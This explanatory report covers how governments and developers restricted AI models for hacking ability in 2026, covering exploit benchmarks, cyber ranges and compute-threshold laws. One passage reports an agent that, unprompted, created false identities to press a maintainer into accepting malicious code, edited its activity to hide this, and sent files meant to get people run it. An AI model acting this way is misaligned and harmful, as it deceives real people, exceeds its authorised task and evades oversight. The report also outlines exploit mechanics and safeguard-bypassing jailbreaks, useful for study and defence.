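# How governments and developers separate everyday AI models from models restricted for their hacking ability

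## Everyday assistants, hacking ability and the restrictions of 2026

In 2026 the United States government and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) began to restrict access to a few AI models because those models were unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Other models stayed on general sale, and people kept using them to write software, answer email and look things up. To restrict a model, a company might keep it from the public altogether, sell a version with some abilities blocked, or admit only customers it had vetted. In April, Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, made its own decision about what to restrict. Officials and other developers have since made further decisions, using criteria that are not always consistent.

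### What a general-purpose model does

A general-purpose model is an AI model that its developer sells for many ordinary tasks. Most are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, one fragment at a time, using patterns learned in training. These patterns are stored in a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. On its own, the model only returns output. To act on anything, it needs a harness, or scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and a memory and runs it in a loop.

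When someone asks an assistant to deal with email, the harness fetches the messages, the model writes a summary or a draft reply, and the harness saves or sends the draft. Programming works the same way but takes more turns. The model reads some files and proposes a change, and the harness runs the program's tests. If a test fails, the harness sends the error message back to the model, which tries again. The jobs can be very large. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June, it passed on a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had made a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand.

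### From a flaw to an intrusion

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account by Anthropic staff, describes one in FFmpeg, which handles video for nearly every major online service. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which part of the picture, using the number 65,535 to mean "no owner". An attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices, and the slice numbered 65,535 then looks the same as empty space. The program treats a nonexistent block as real, writes data outside the proper area of memory, and crashes. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. Human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed it ever since.

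An exploit is code, or a procedure, that makes use of a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities are never turned into exploits, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack. Their clearest example of a complete exploit concerns FreeBSD, an operating system. Its file-sharing service accepted up to 400 bytes of incoming data but copied them into a space that held only 96. The excess overwrote memory that controls what the processor does next. An attacker could therefore chain together fragments of code already on the machine to add their own key to the list of keys that give full control of it. The chain was more than 1,000 bytes long and only 200 would fit at a time, so the exploit sent it in six requests.

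A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. Once the flaw is public and a repair (a patch) exists, it becomes an N-day, which still endangers every machine without the patch.

An intrusion is the whole operation against a real target, in which the attacker surveys the network, gets into one machine, moves from there to others and reaches whatever is worth stealing or damaging. Attackers use stolen passwords and careless settings as well as exploits. Researchers test models' ability to carry out intrusions on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack harms nobody. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of its ranges, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network.

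### Dual use and the means of control

Nearly all of this work is dual use, meaning it is useful to both defenders and attackers. A company must find a flaw before it can repair it, and sometimes only an attempted exploit shows whether the flaw matters. Carlini and colleagues wrote, for example, that they might have judged the FreeBSD flaw harmless from the source code alone, because a standard protection normally stops such overflows. The working exploit showed that the protection was missing in that part of the system.

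Developers worry about uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with existing tools and models. Explaining a well-documented flaw gives little uplift, since a search engine would do as well, but providing a working exploit to someone with no training gives a great deal.

Developers try to prevent harmful uses of hacking ability with safeguards, which include the model's training, filters on its use, monitoring, and rules about who gets access. A classifier is one such filter, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Because the same skills have legitimate uses, classifiers also block harmless requests. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers intervene in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some interventions are mistakes. A jailbreak is a prompting method that bypasses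 a model's safeguards. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to rule out every general-purpose jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

These controls depend on who holds the weights. A closed model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten a filter or cut off a customer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

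### The April decision on Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and chose not to put it on general sale. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company described it as a general-purpose frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability then available, and said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days over a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

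The method needed little expertise. Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, gave the model a short prompt essentially asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it read, run and test the program as it chose. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

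Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, which was then on general sale, had turned flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines damage from a hostile web page, so these exploits might not have worked against an ordinary user. Carlini and colleagues also reported that the model found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but had not managed to exploit any of them that way after several thousand scans.

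Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that their greatest concern had been the model's ability to build exploits and join them into complete attacks, more than its ability to find complex flaws. Anthropic urged defenders without access to Mythos Preview to search for vulnerabilities with the models already on sale, which fits this account.

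Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It began with eleven outside partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

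Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped eventually to sell other "Mythos-class" models, its term for models at least as capable, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous output. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, the company wrote that no developer, including Anthropic, yet had strong enough safeguards. It repeated this on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which also forecast that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. One week later, with the class no less capable, Anthropic declared its new safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public.

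Early opinion on the April decision was divided. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, applauded the companies in a statement that MeriTalk carried. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some analysts suspected a marketing motive. It also quoted Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who was struck by how far everyone now depended on the judgement of a few private actors with no public accountability. In June the security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complained that Anthropic would not publish the details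 needed to check.

Anthropic's figures from May address part of that complaint. By then it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. In a separate search of open-source software, reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 reports that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real flaws and 62.4 per cent as high or critical. The findings are therefore mostly real, though the model overstates their severity fairly often. It is harder to tell whether another model would have found the same flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Because the versions differed, the comparison is only suggestive. The evidence that Mythos Preview was exceptional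 is stronger for exploits and intrusions, where Anthropic ran the same test on two models and a government institute ran its own.

### April to December 2026

The Trump administration took office determined to free AI from government constraints. But by early May it was considering a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

- 7 April: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release and starts Project Glasswing.
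- 5 May: The Commerce Department announces agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June: President Trump issues Executive Order 14409, under which the government asks developers for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported.
- 2 June: Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.
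- 9 June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to Glasswing partners.
- Later in June: Anthropic suspends access to both models, which it afterwards restores.
- 26 June: OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).
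- 29 September: The White House presents an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported.
- 6 October: Anthropic opens three tiers of access to its cyber capabilities for security professionals who qualify.
- 5 November: OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.
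- 30 November: Anthropic announces a six-week delay to its newest model while it improves its safeguards, as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported.
- 1 December: The AI Security Institute reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, have solved its hardest cyber range.

### By what criterion?

Mythos Preview does not fit the simplest rule, which would be to restrict models built for hacking and leave alone those built for office work and programming. Anthropic presented it as a general-purpose model, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not explicitly trained it to hack. Developers, officials and critics have used or proposed several other criteria for deciding which models to restrict.

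1. Training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making the model, which serves as a rough proxy for its general capability.
2. Measured hacking ability, as exploit tests and cyber ranges record it.
3. Official designation. The American category of "covered frontier model" depends on a classified threshold, and in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the administration had still not published its framework.
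4. Safeguards, and how well they withstand people who try to get past them.
5. The identity of the user, so that a vetted defender receives what a stranger does not.
6. What other tools can already do, since withholding a model achieves little if a free one gives an attacker the same help.

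## Whether skill at coding can be separated from skill at hacking

All of these criteria would be easier to apply if hacking ability belonged to one kind of model and ordinary programming ability to another. One argument holds that no such division is possible. It runs as follows:

1. A model that fixes a flaw must first find it.
2. Skill at hacking grows out of general skill at coding and reasoning, combined with the ability to work for long periods without help.
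3. Each better coding model is therefore a better hacking model too.

Developers compete to sell the best coding model. If skill at coding cannot be separated from skill at hacking, their everyday models will keep reaching whatever level of hacking ability led to the last restriction. Officials will then have to restrict everyday models or raise the level at which restrictions apply.

### Fixing a flaw and finding it

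Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, describe a case in which nobody could tell from the request whether it was meant to repair code or attack it. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to comply. As Anthropic understood it, officials had reacted to a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it, which is a routine request from programmers.

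Defensive work can also use methods that resemble an attacker's. In July, engineers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that runs the cyber ranges, used several frontier models to search AISI's own research platform for configuration mistakes. Every model found something worth patching. The engineers combined several techniques and built attacks in stages, and AISI compared this with the skills its ranges test.

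Still, much routine patching involves no discovery, because the programmer only has to understand a report that somebody else has written. Even when a model finds the flaw itself, the repair seldom requires an exploit. A programmer can add a missing length check without knowing how an attacker would use the overflow to take over the machine. Security teams sometimes need the exploit to judge how serious a flaw is, as the FreeBSD case showed, but most people who use a model for code do not. The need to find flaws before fixing them therefore ties coding only to the first stage of hacking.

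Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, on 24 July. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that every user may search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards had not allowed, but that exploit writing is still blocked.

### Where hacking skill comes from

Anthropic's account of its models supports the claim that hacking skill comes with general ability. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the model's skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 had no specific cyber training and that its hacking skill probably reflects general gains. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check these claims. The data also include public web pages, where published exploits and security tutorials are easy to find, so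 a model with no special training in hacking has probably still learned a good deal about it.

Evidence from outside the companies comes from how quickly models are improving at hacking and at coding. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, ranks hacking tasks by the time a human expert needs for them and estimates the longest task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, that task length was 16 minutes. In February AISI estimated that the length models could manage had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Results from METR, a research non-profit that makes similar estimates for software engineering, imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

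The two curves rise at nearly the same speed, as the argument predicts. But they would also rise together if developers were improving the two skills separately, or if both skills depended mainly on how long a model can work without losing track of the task. And since each curve follows the best models of its time, neither shows that a particular coding model hacks as well as its coding scores suggest. The tests are also becoming too easy to measure further gains. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even under a tight limit on the amount of text it could process.

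### The simulated corporate attack

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports on two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each task tests one or two skills, and the hardest normally require deep security expertise. The other test, a cyber range called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines.

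The attacking model starts inside the network but without any passwords. It has to survey the machines, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between parts of the network and take data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. The model works in a simple loop with a standard kit of hacking tools, and may process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

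In April, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed it.

A second developer reached the same level within weeks. AISI names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack, The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts and solved 71.4 per cent of the expert capture-the-flag tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. This gap is too small to rank the models, because it is smaller than the gap between Mythos Preview's 68.6 per cent and the 73 per cent that AISI reported for it on expert tasks in April.

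Although the two models had about the same measured hacking ability, Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to its chosen partners, while OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public in ChatGPT and through the interface that other companies use to build products. The Decoder concluded that Anthropic might not have needed its extra caution, or that critics might be right to suspect that a shortage of computing power was behind the slow release.

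Later results were higher. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by August four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's counterpart to AISI.) The testers had switched off the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

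The ranges are also easier than most real targets. Nobody defends the networks, no security software runs on them, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Two companies reached this level almost together, which is important to the separability argument. Anthropic described its model as general-purpose but withheld it, while OpenAI offered its model to the public in ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that AISI saw the results as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. That is a more natural explanation than two independent decisions to build a hacking model, although it depends on what the companies disclose about their training.

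### Exploits and whole attacks

A model that is good at finding software flaws may be poor at exploiting them. *How scary is Claude Mythos* reports that Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla find vulnerabilities in Firefox but almost never turned one into a working exploit, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded 72 per cent of the time.

The joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows a similar gap between models from different developers. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a known flaw and tries to exploit it in stages, from reaching the faulty code and crashing it to making the browser run any code the attacker chooses. UK AISI and CAISI found that the leading American models reached the final stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

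The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* contrasts this result with Kimi K3's strong scores on general benchmarks and offers a possible explanation. An American official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable. Because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, that training data would have contained plenty of good code but very few exploits. The explanation depends on an allegation, and The Decoder does not claim to have proved it. If the explanation is correct, the choice of training examples can produce a model that codes much better than it hacks.

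Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, a cyber range that tests a complete network attack, than its exploit scores would suggest. It completed an average of 17 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Success on the range therefore does not require the most advanced exploit skills. A model that plans and persists can get far into a weakly defended network by easier routes, such as using stolen passwords.

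Persistence and planning matter separately from technical skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, with Opus 4.6 and found them about equal on short hacking tasks. On the range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long operation. AISI also considers its few ranges weaker evidence than its many short tasks.

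Harder conditions expose more of these weaknesses. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June benchmark covering several simulated networks, found that frontier systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks, including some that required moving deeper into a network after the first break-in. But the systems also overlooked hidden ways in, succeeded on one run and failed on the next, and fell for honeypots, decoys that defenders set up to catch intruders. The paper concluded that they could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. The models have changed since June, and AISI's December results on a harder range suggest that at least some of these limits have eased.

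This evidence counts against the claim that a better coding model is always a better hacking model, but it is less helpful for separating everyday products from restricted ones. Customers want a coding assistant that can work through a long job without supervision, and a long attack requires the same persistence. Exploit writing is the one skill that hackers need and ordinary programmers rarely need, so it is the natural one for an AI developer to try to leave out.

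### Attempts to hold hacking skill down

Anthropic tried to lower the hacking skill of Claude Opus 4.7, its first release after the announcement of Mythos Preview, without lowering the model's other skills. ITPro reported that the company told customers it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training.

Anthropic's attempt to limit Opus 4.7's hacking skill through training had a modest result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising Anthropic's documentation in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, put the model ahead of Opus 4.6 in overall capability and about level with it in hacking. One would expect this if the training had worked, but it doesn't show how much skill the training removed, because there was no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the intervention to compare it with. The model could still hack. The Decoder reported that it solved 48.6 per cent of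 AISI's expert tasks, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

Hacking skill began to rise again with the next model in the series, Opus 4.8. Tested without its safeguards, it did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests, though it was still far behind Mythos Preview. CyberScoop judged that even Opus 4.8 had impressive, if not unique, dual-use abilities.

Opus 5 is the better test because its general ability is close to that of the restricted models. Anthropic reports that on many evaluations it is comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and sometimes ahead of them. In one cyber test, models had to find flaws in open-source programs and then exploit them with little human guidance. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell well short at exploiting them. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Anthropic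 describes the gap as deliberate, saying it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

The lack of special training in hacking cannot by itself explain why Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits. Anthropic says Mythos Preview had no such training either, yet it was the best exploit writer the company had tested up to that point. Mythos 5 may simply be a stronger model in ways that show up in exploit writing but not in general benchmarks. Anthropic says Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

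The gap in hacking ability between everyday and restricted models seems to be stable. Anthropic found that a later model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it reported, including three tests of exploit writing. A company can therefore sell a model that is excellent at coding but clearly worse than the best models at writing exploits, even if it doesn't know exactly how it produced one. But both kinds of model have become better at hacking. Among the everyday models, Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7, and Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8.

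A more thorough method would be to remove the dangerous material before training. In October AISI assessed this kind of filtering in open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trained the model further. Filtering may be easier in biology, where a developer can leave out data on particular organisms, than in coding, where a model learns how computer memory works and how it fails from the same code.

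### Email and phishing

A developer can try to remove the specialised, dangerous part of programming skill, but skill at writing email has no such part. Phishing, a common way into company networks, means sending a message that tricks the recipient into giving up a password, opening a malicious file or approving something they should refuse. A phishing message may be word for word the same as a genuine request from the accounts department. It is an attack because of who sends it and where the link leads, and the model that drafts the text may have no information about either.

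The tests that decide which models count as dangerous hackers also leave out phishing. The Last Ones, a cyber range, starts with the attacker already inside the network, where a successful phishing message would have put them. An attacker could use any cheap model to write the message and a stronger one for the rest of the attack. AISI has a separate framework for measuring how much models assist with fraud and cybercrime, but a model's score on a cyber range doesn't measure how well it deceives people.

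How much AI-written phishing has changed attacks is disputed. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security writer Joshua Saxe, who opposes such restrictions, argues that tools for AI-assisted deception have been widely available for a few years without revolutionising attackers' operations. He accepts that attackers use AI for phishing, translation and research on their targets. But he reads reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as showing that AI mostly strengthens existing tactics, with research and deception among those that benefit most.

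Saxe gives no figures for how often people fall for AI-written messages or how many break-ins began with one. The absence of a visible crisis is also weak evidence, since victims rarely learn who or what wrote the message. His account is compatible with a large increase in the number and quality of phishing messages, as long as the resulting attacks look much as they did before. But it does support the narrower claim that, if attackers have had adequate writing tools for years, withholding the newest model from people who want help with their email will do little to stop phishing.

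A frontier model may add more when it runs the whole deception itself. In July AISI set seven models a hacking challenge. The models had access to the open internet, and the developers' cyber filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 of the 122 runs, in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, and a version of GPT-5.6 took the other two.

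In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to place malicious code in a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run the code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI had never seen a model under test direct such deception at real people.

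The conditions were unusual. AISI could not establish how far the agent believed the exercise was fictional, and in some runs faulty instructions had led it to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Still, a much weaker model could probably have written the individual messages. Beyond writing them, the agent did research, used false identities and kept going after a refusal, all of which are part of the general autonomy that developers are building into everyday assistants.

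The deception failed. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases people had only narrowly avoided it, by being vigilant.

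## Lines drawn by training compute, company size and general capability

The laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) classify models first by how much computation went into training them, and the state laws also use company size. Most legislators have avoided measuring hacking ability directly.

A developer can work out its training compute and company size before it has a model to test, whereas measuring hacking ability takes a finished model, skilled testers and a choice of tasks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires a yearly review of its own definitions (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Reviewers must aim for simple definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. Outsiders could not verify the federal category of covered frontier model, because its threshold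 is classified. The California legislature also wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, though it conceded that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation is:

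C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (in many large models, only some of the total), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Each parameter used takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameter.

Anthropic does not publish these numbers for Claude, so outsiders guess. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and trained on about 60 tokens for each. That makes 27 trillion tokens, and the estimate is:

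6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations

California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, so these models would fall below it. Nesov had previously assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which by the same formula gives 3 × 10²⁶, three times the threshold. He lowered his guesses only after Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ operations, so the lower estimate does not independently confirm the company's figure.

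An inspector with access to a data centre could check the total another way, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 25,000 chips would need about 84 days to perform 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Chip purchases and electricity use leave records, so an inspector who can see those records can verify compute more easily than skill.

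The count also depends on which stages of training it includes. After a model learns from text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. SB 53 counts this stage and any later fine-tuning. A model that had used 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations on text would cross California's line if the later stages added about 37% more.

### What California requires

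California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. If a frontier developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, setting out the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and weighs the results when deciding whether to release a model. It must summarise its risk assessments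 for each frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

None of this lets an official stop a release. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue that qualifies it as large. Breaking its own framework counts as a violation, so a promise in the framework never to release a model above a certain level of hacking ability would have some legal force. But the company could rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

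The law covers hacking more narrowly than its purpose suggests. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers expert help to a human wrongdoer if it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital network in which a criminal directs the model step by step would therefore normally fall outside the definition, however much the model helped.

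SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or website, but not a rival's model, to show that its own model adds nothing new.

The law does not distinguish between restricted and public release either. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a frontier model to a few dozen partners so they can search their own software for flaws therefore seems to count as deployment.

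*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that SB 53 had not covered a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that the politician Scott Wiener called this a mistake. The law's definitions may explain this gap. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Otherwise, it must report only if the harm reaches the catastrophic level or the model has deceived the developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that exposes private records would usually meet none of these conditions. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

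California designed SB 53 mainly to gather evidence. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. California set the compute threshold to determine who must supply that evidence, not to identify models that are too dangerous to sell.

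### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have taken a similar approach to California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and describes them as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

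Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits, which begin in 2028, could show that a company had misapplied its own tests, which a self-written report might not. But a yearly audit could easily come after the model's release.

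The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and can argue against the label. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU can also designate smaller models directly. Unlike the American thresholds, the EU rules could therefore cover a model that needed little compute but proved unusually good at hacking.

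Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Every company that signs the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code describes cyber offence largely in terms of uplift, meaning that a model might let less skilled attackers do more or make attacks more damaging, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits. This includes criminals who use an AI assistant, whom California's definition leaves out. Signatories define levels of risk in advance, test the model against them, and commit to not releasing it if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

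The EU also has a clear power to restrict a model's release, and none of the duties described for the three American states gives officials a comparable one. Riegler and colleagues explain that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a general-purpose model and, if necessary, restrict its availability. They add that EU enforcement has begun before there is an agreed way to measure the danger. A Commission official who wanted to take a model off the market for its hacking ability would still have to decide which tests to trust.

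### Anthropic's December figures

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he attributed recent gains mostly to better algorithms and wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. backslashN quotes a passage stating that many of the models had used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. According to the same thread, a later clarification said that the figures include reinforcement learning, as California's do.

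A model below the line is not a frontier model under SB 53. Its developer need not publish a transparency report for it or include it in a safety framework, and the law encourages but does not require the reporting of incidents that involve it. The law's whistleblower protections cover risks from any foundation model, including those below the line, but apply only to people who work at a company that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above it. A company whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under the law, however large it was.

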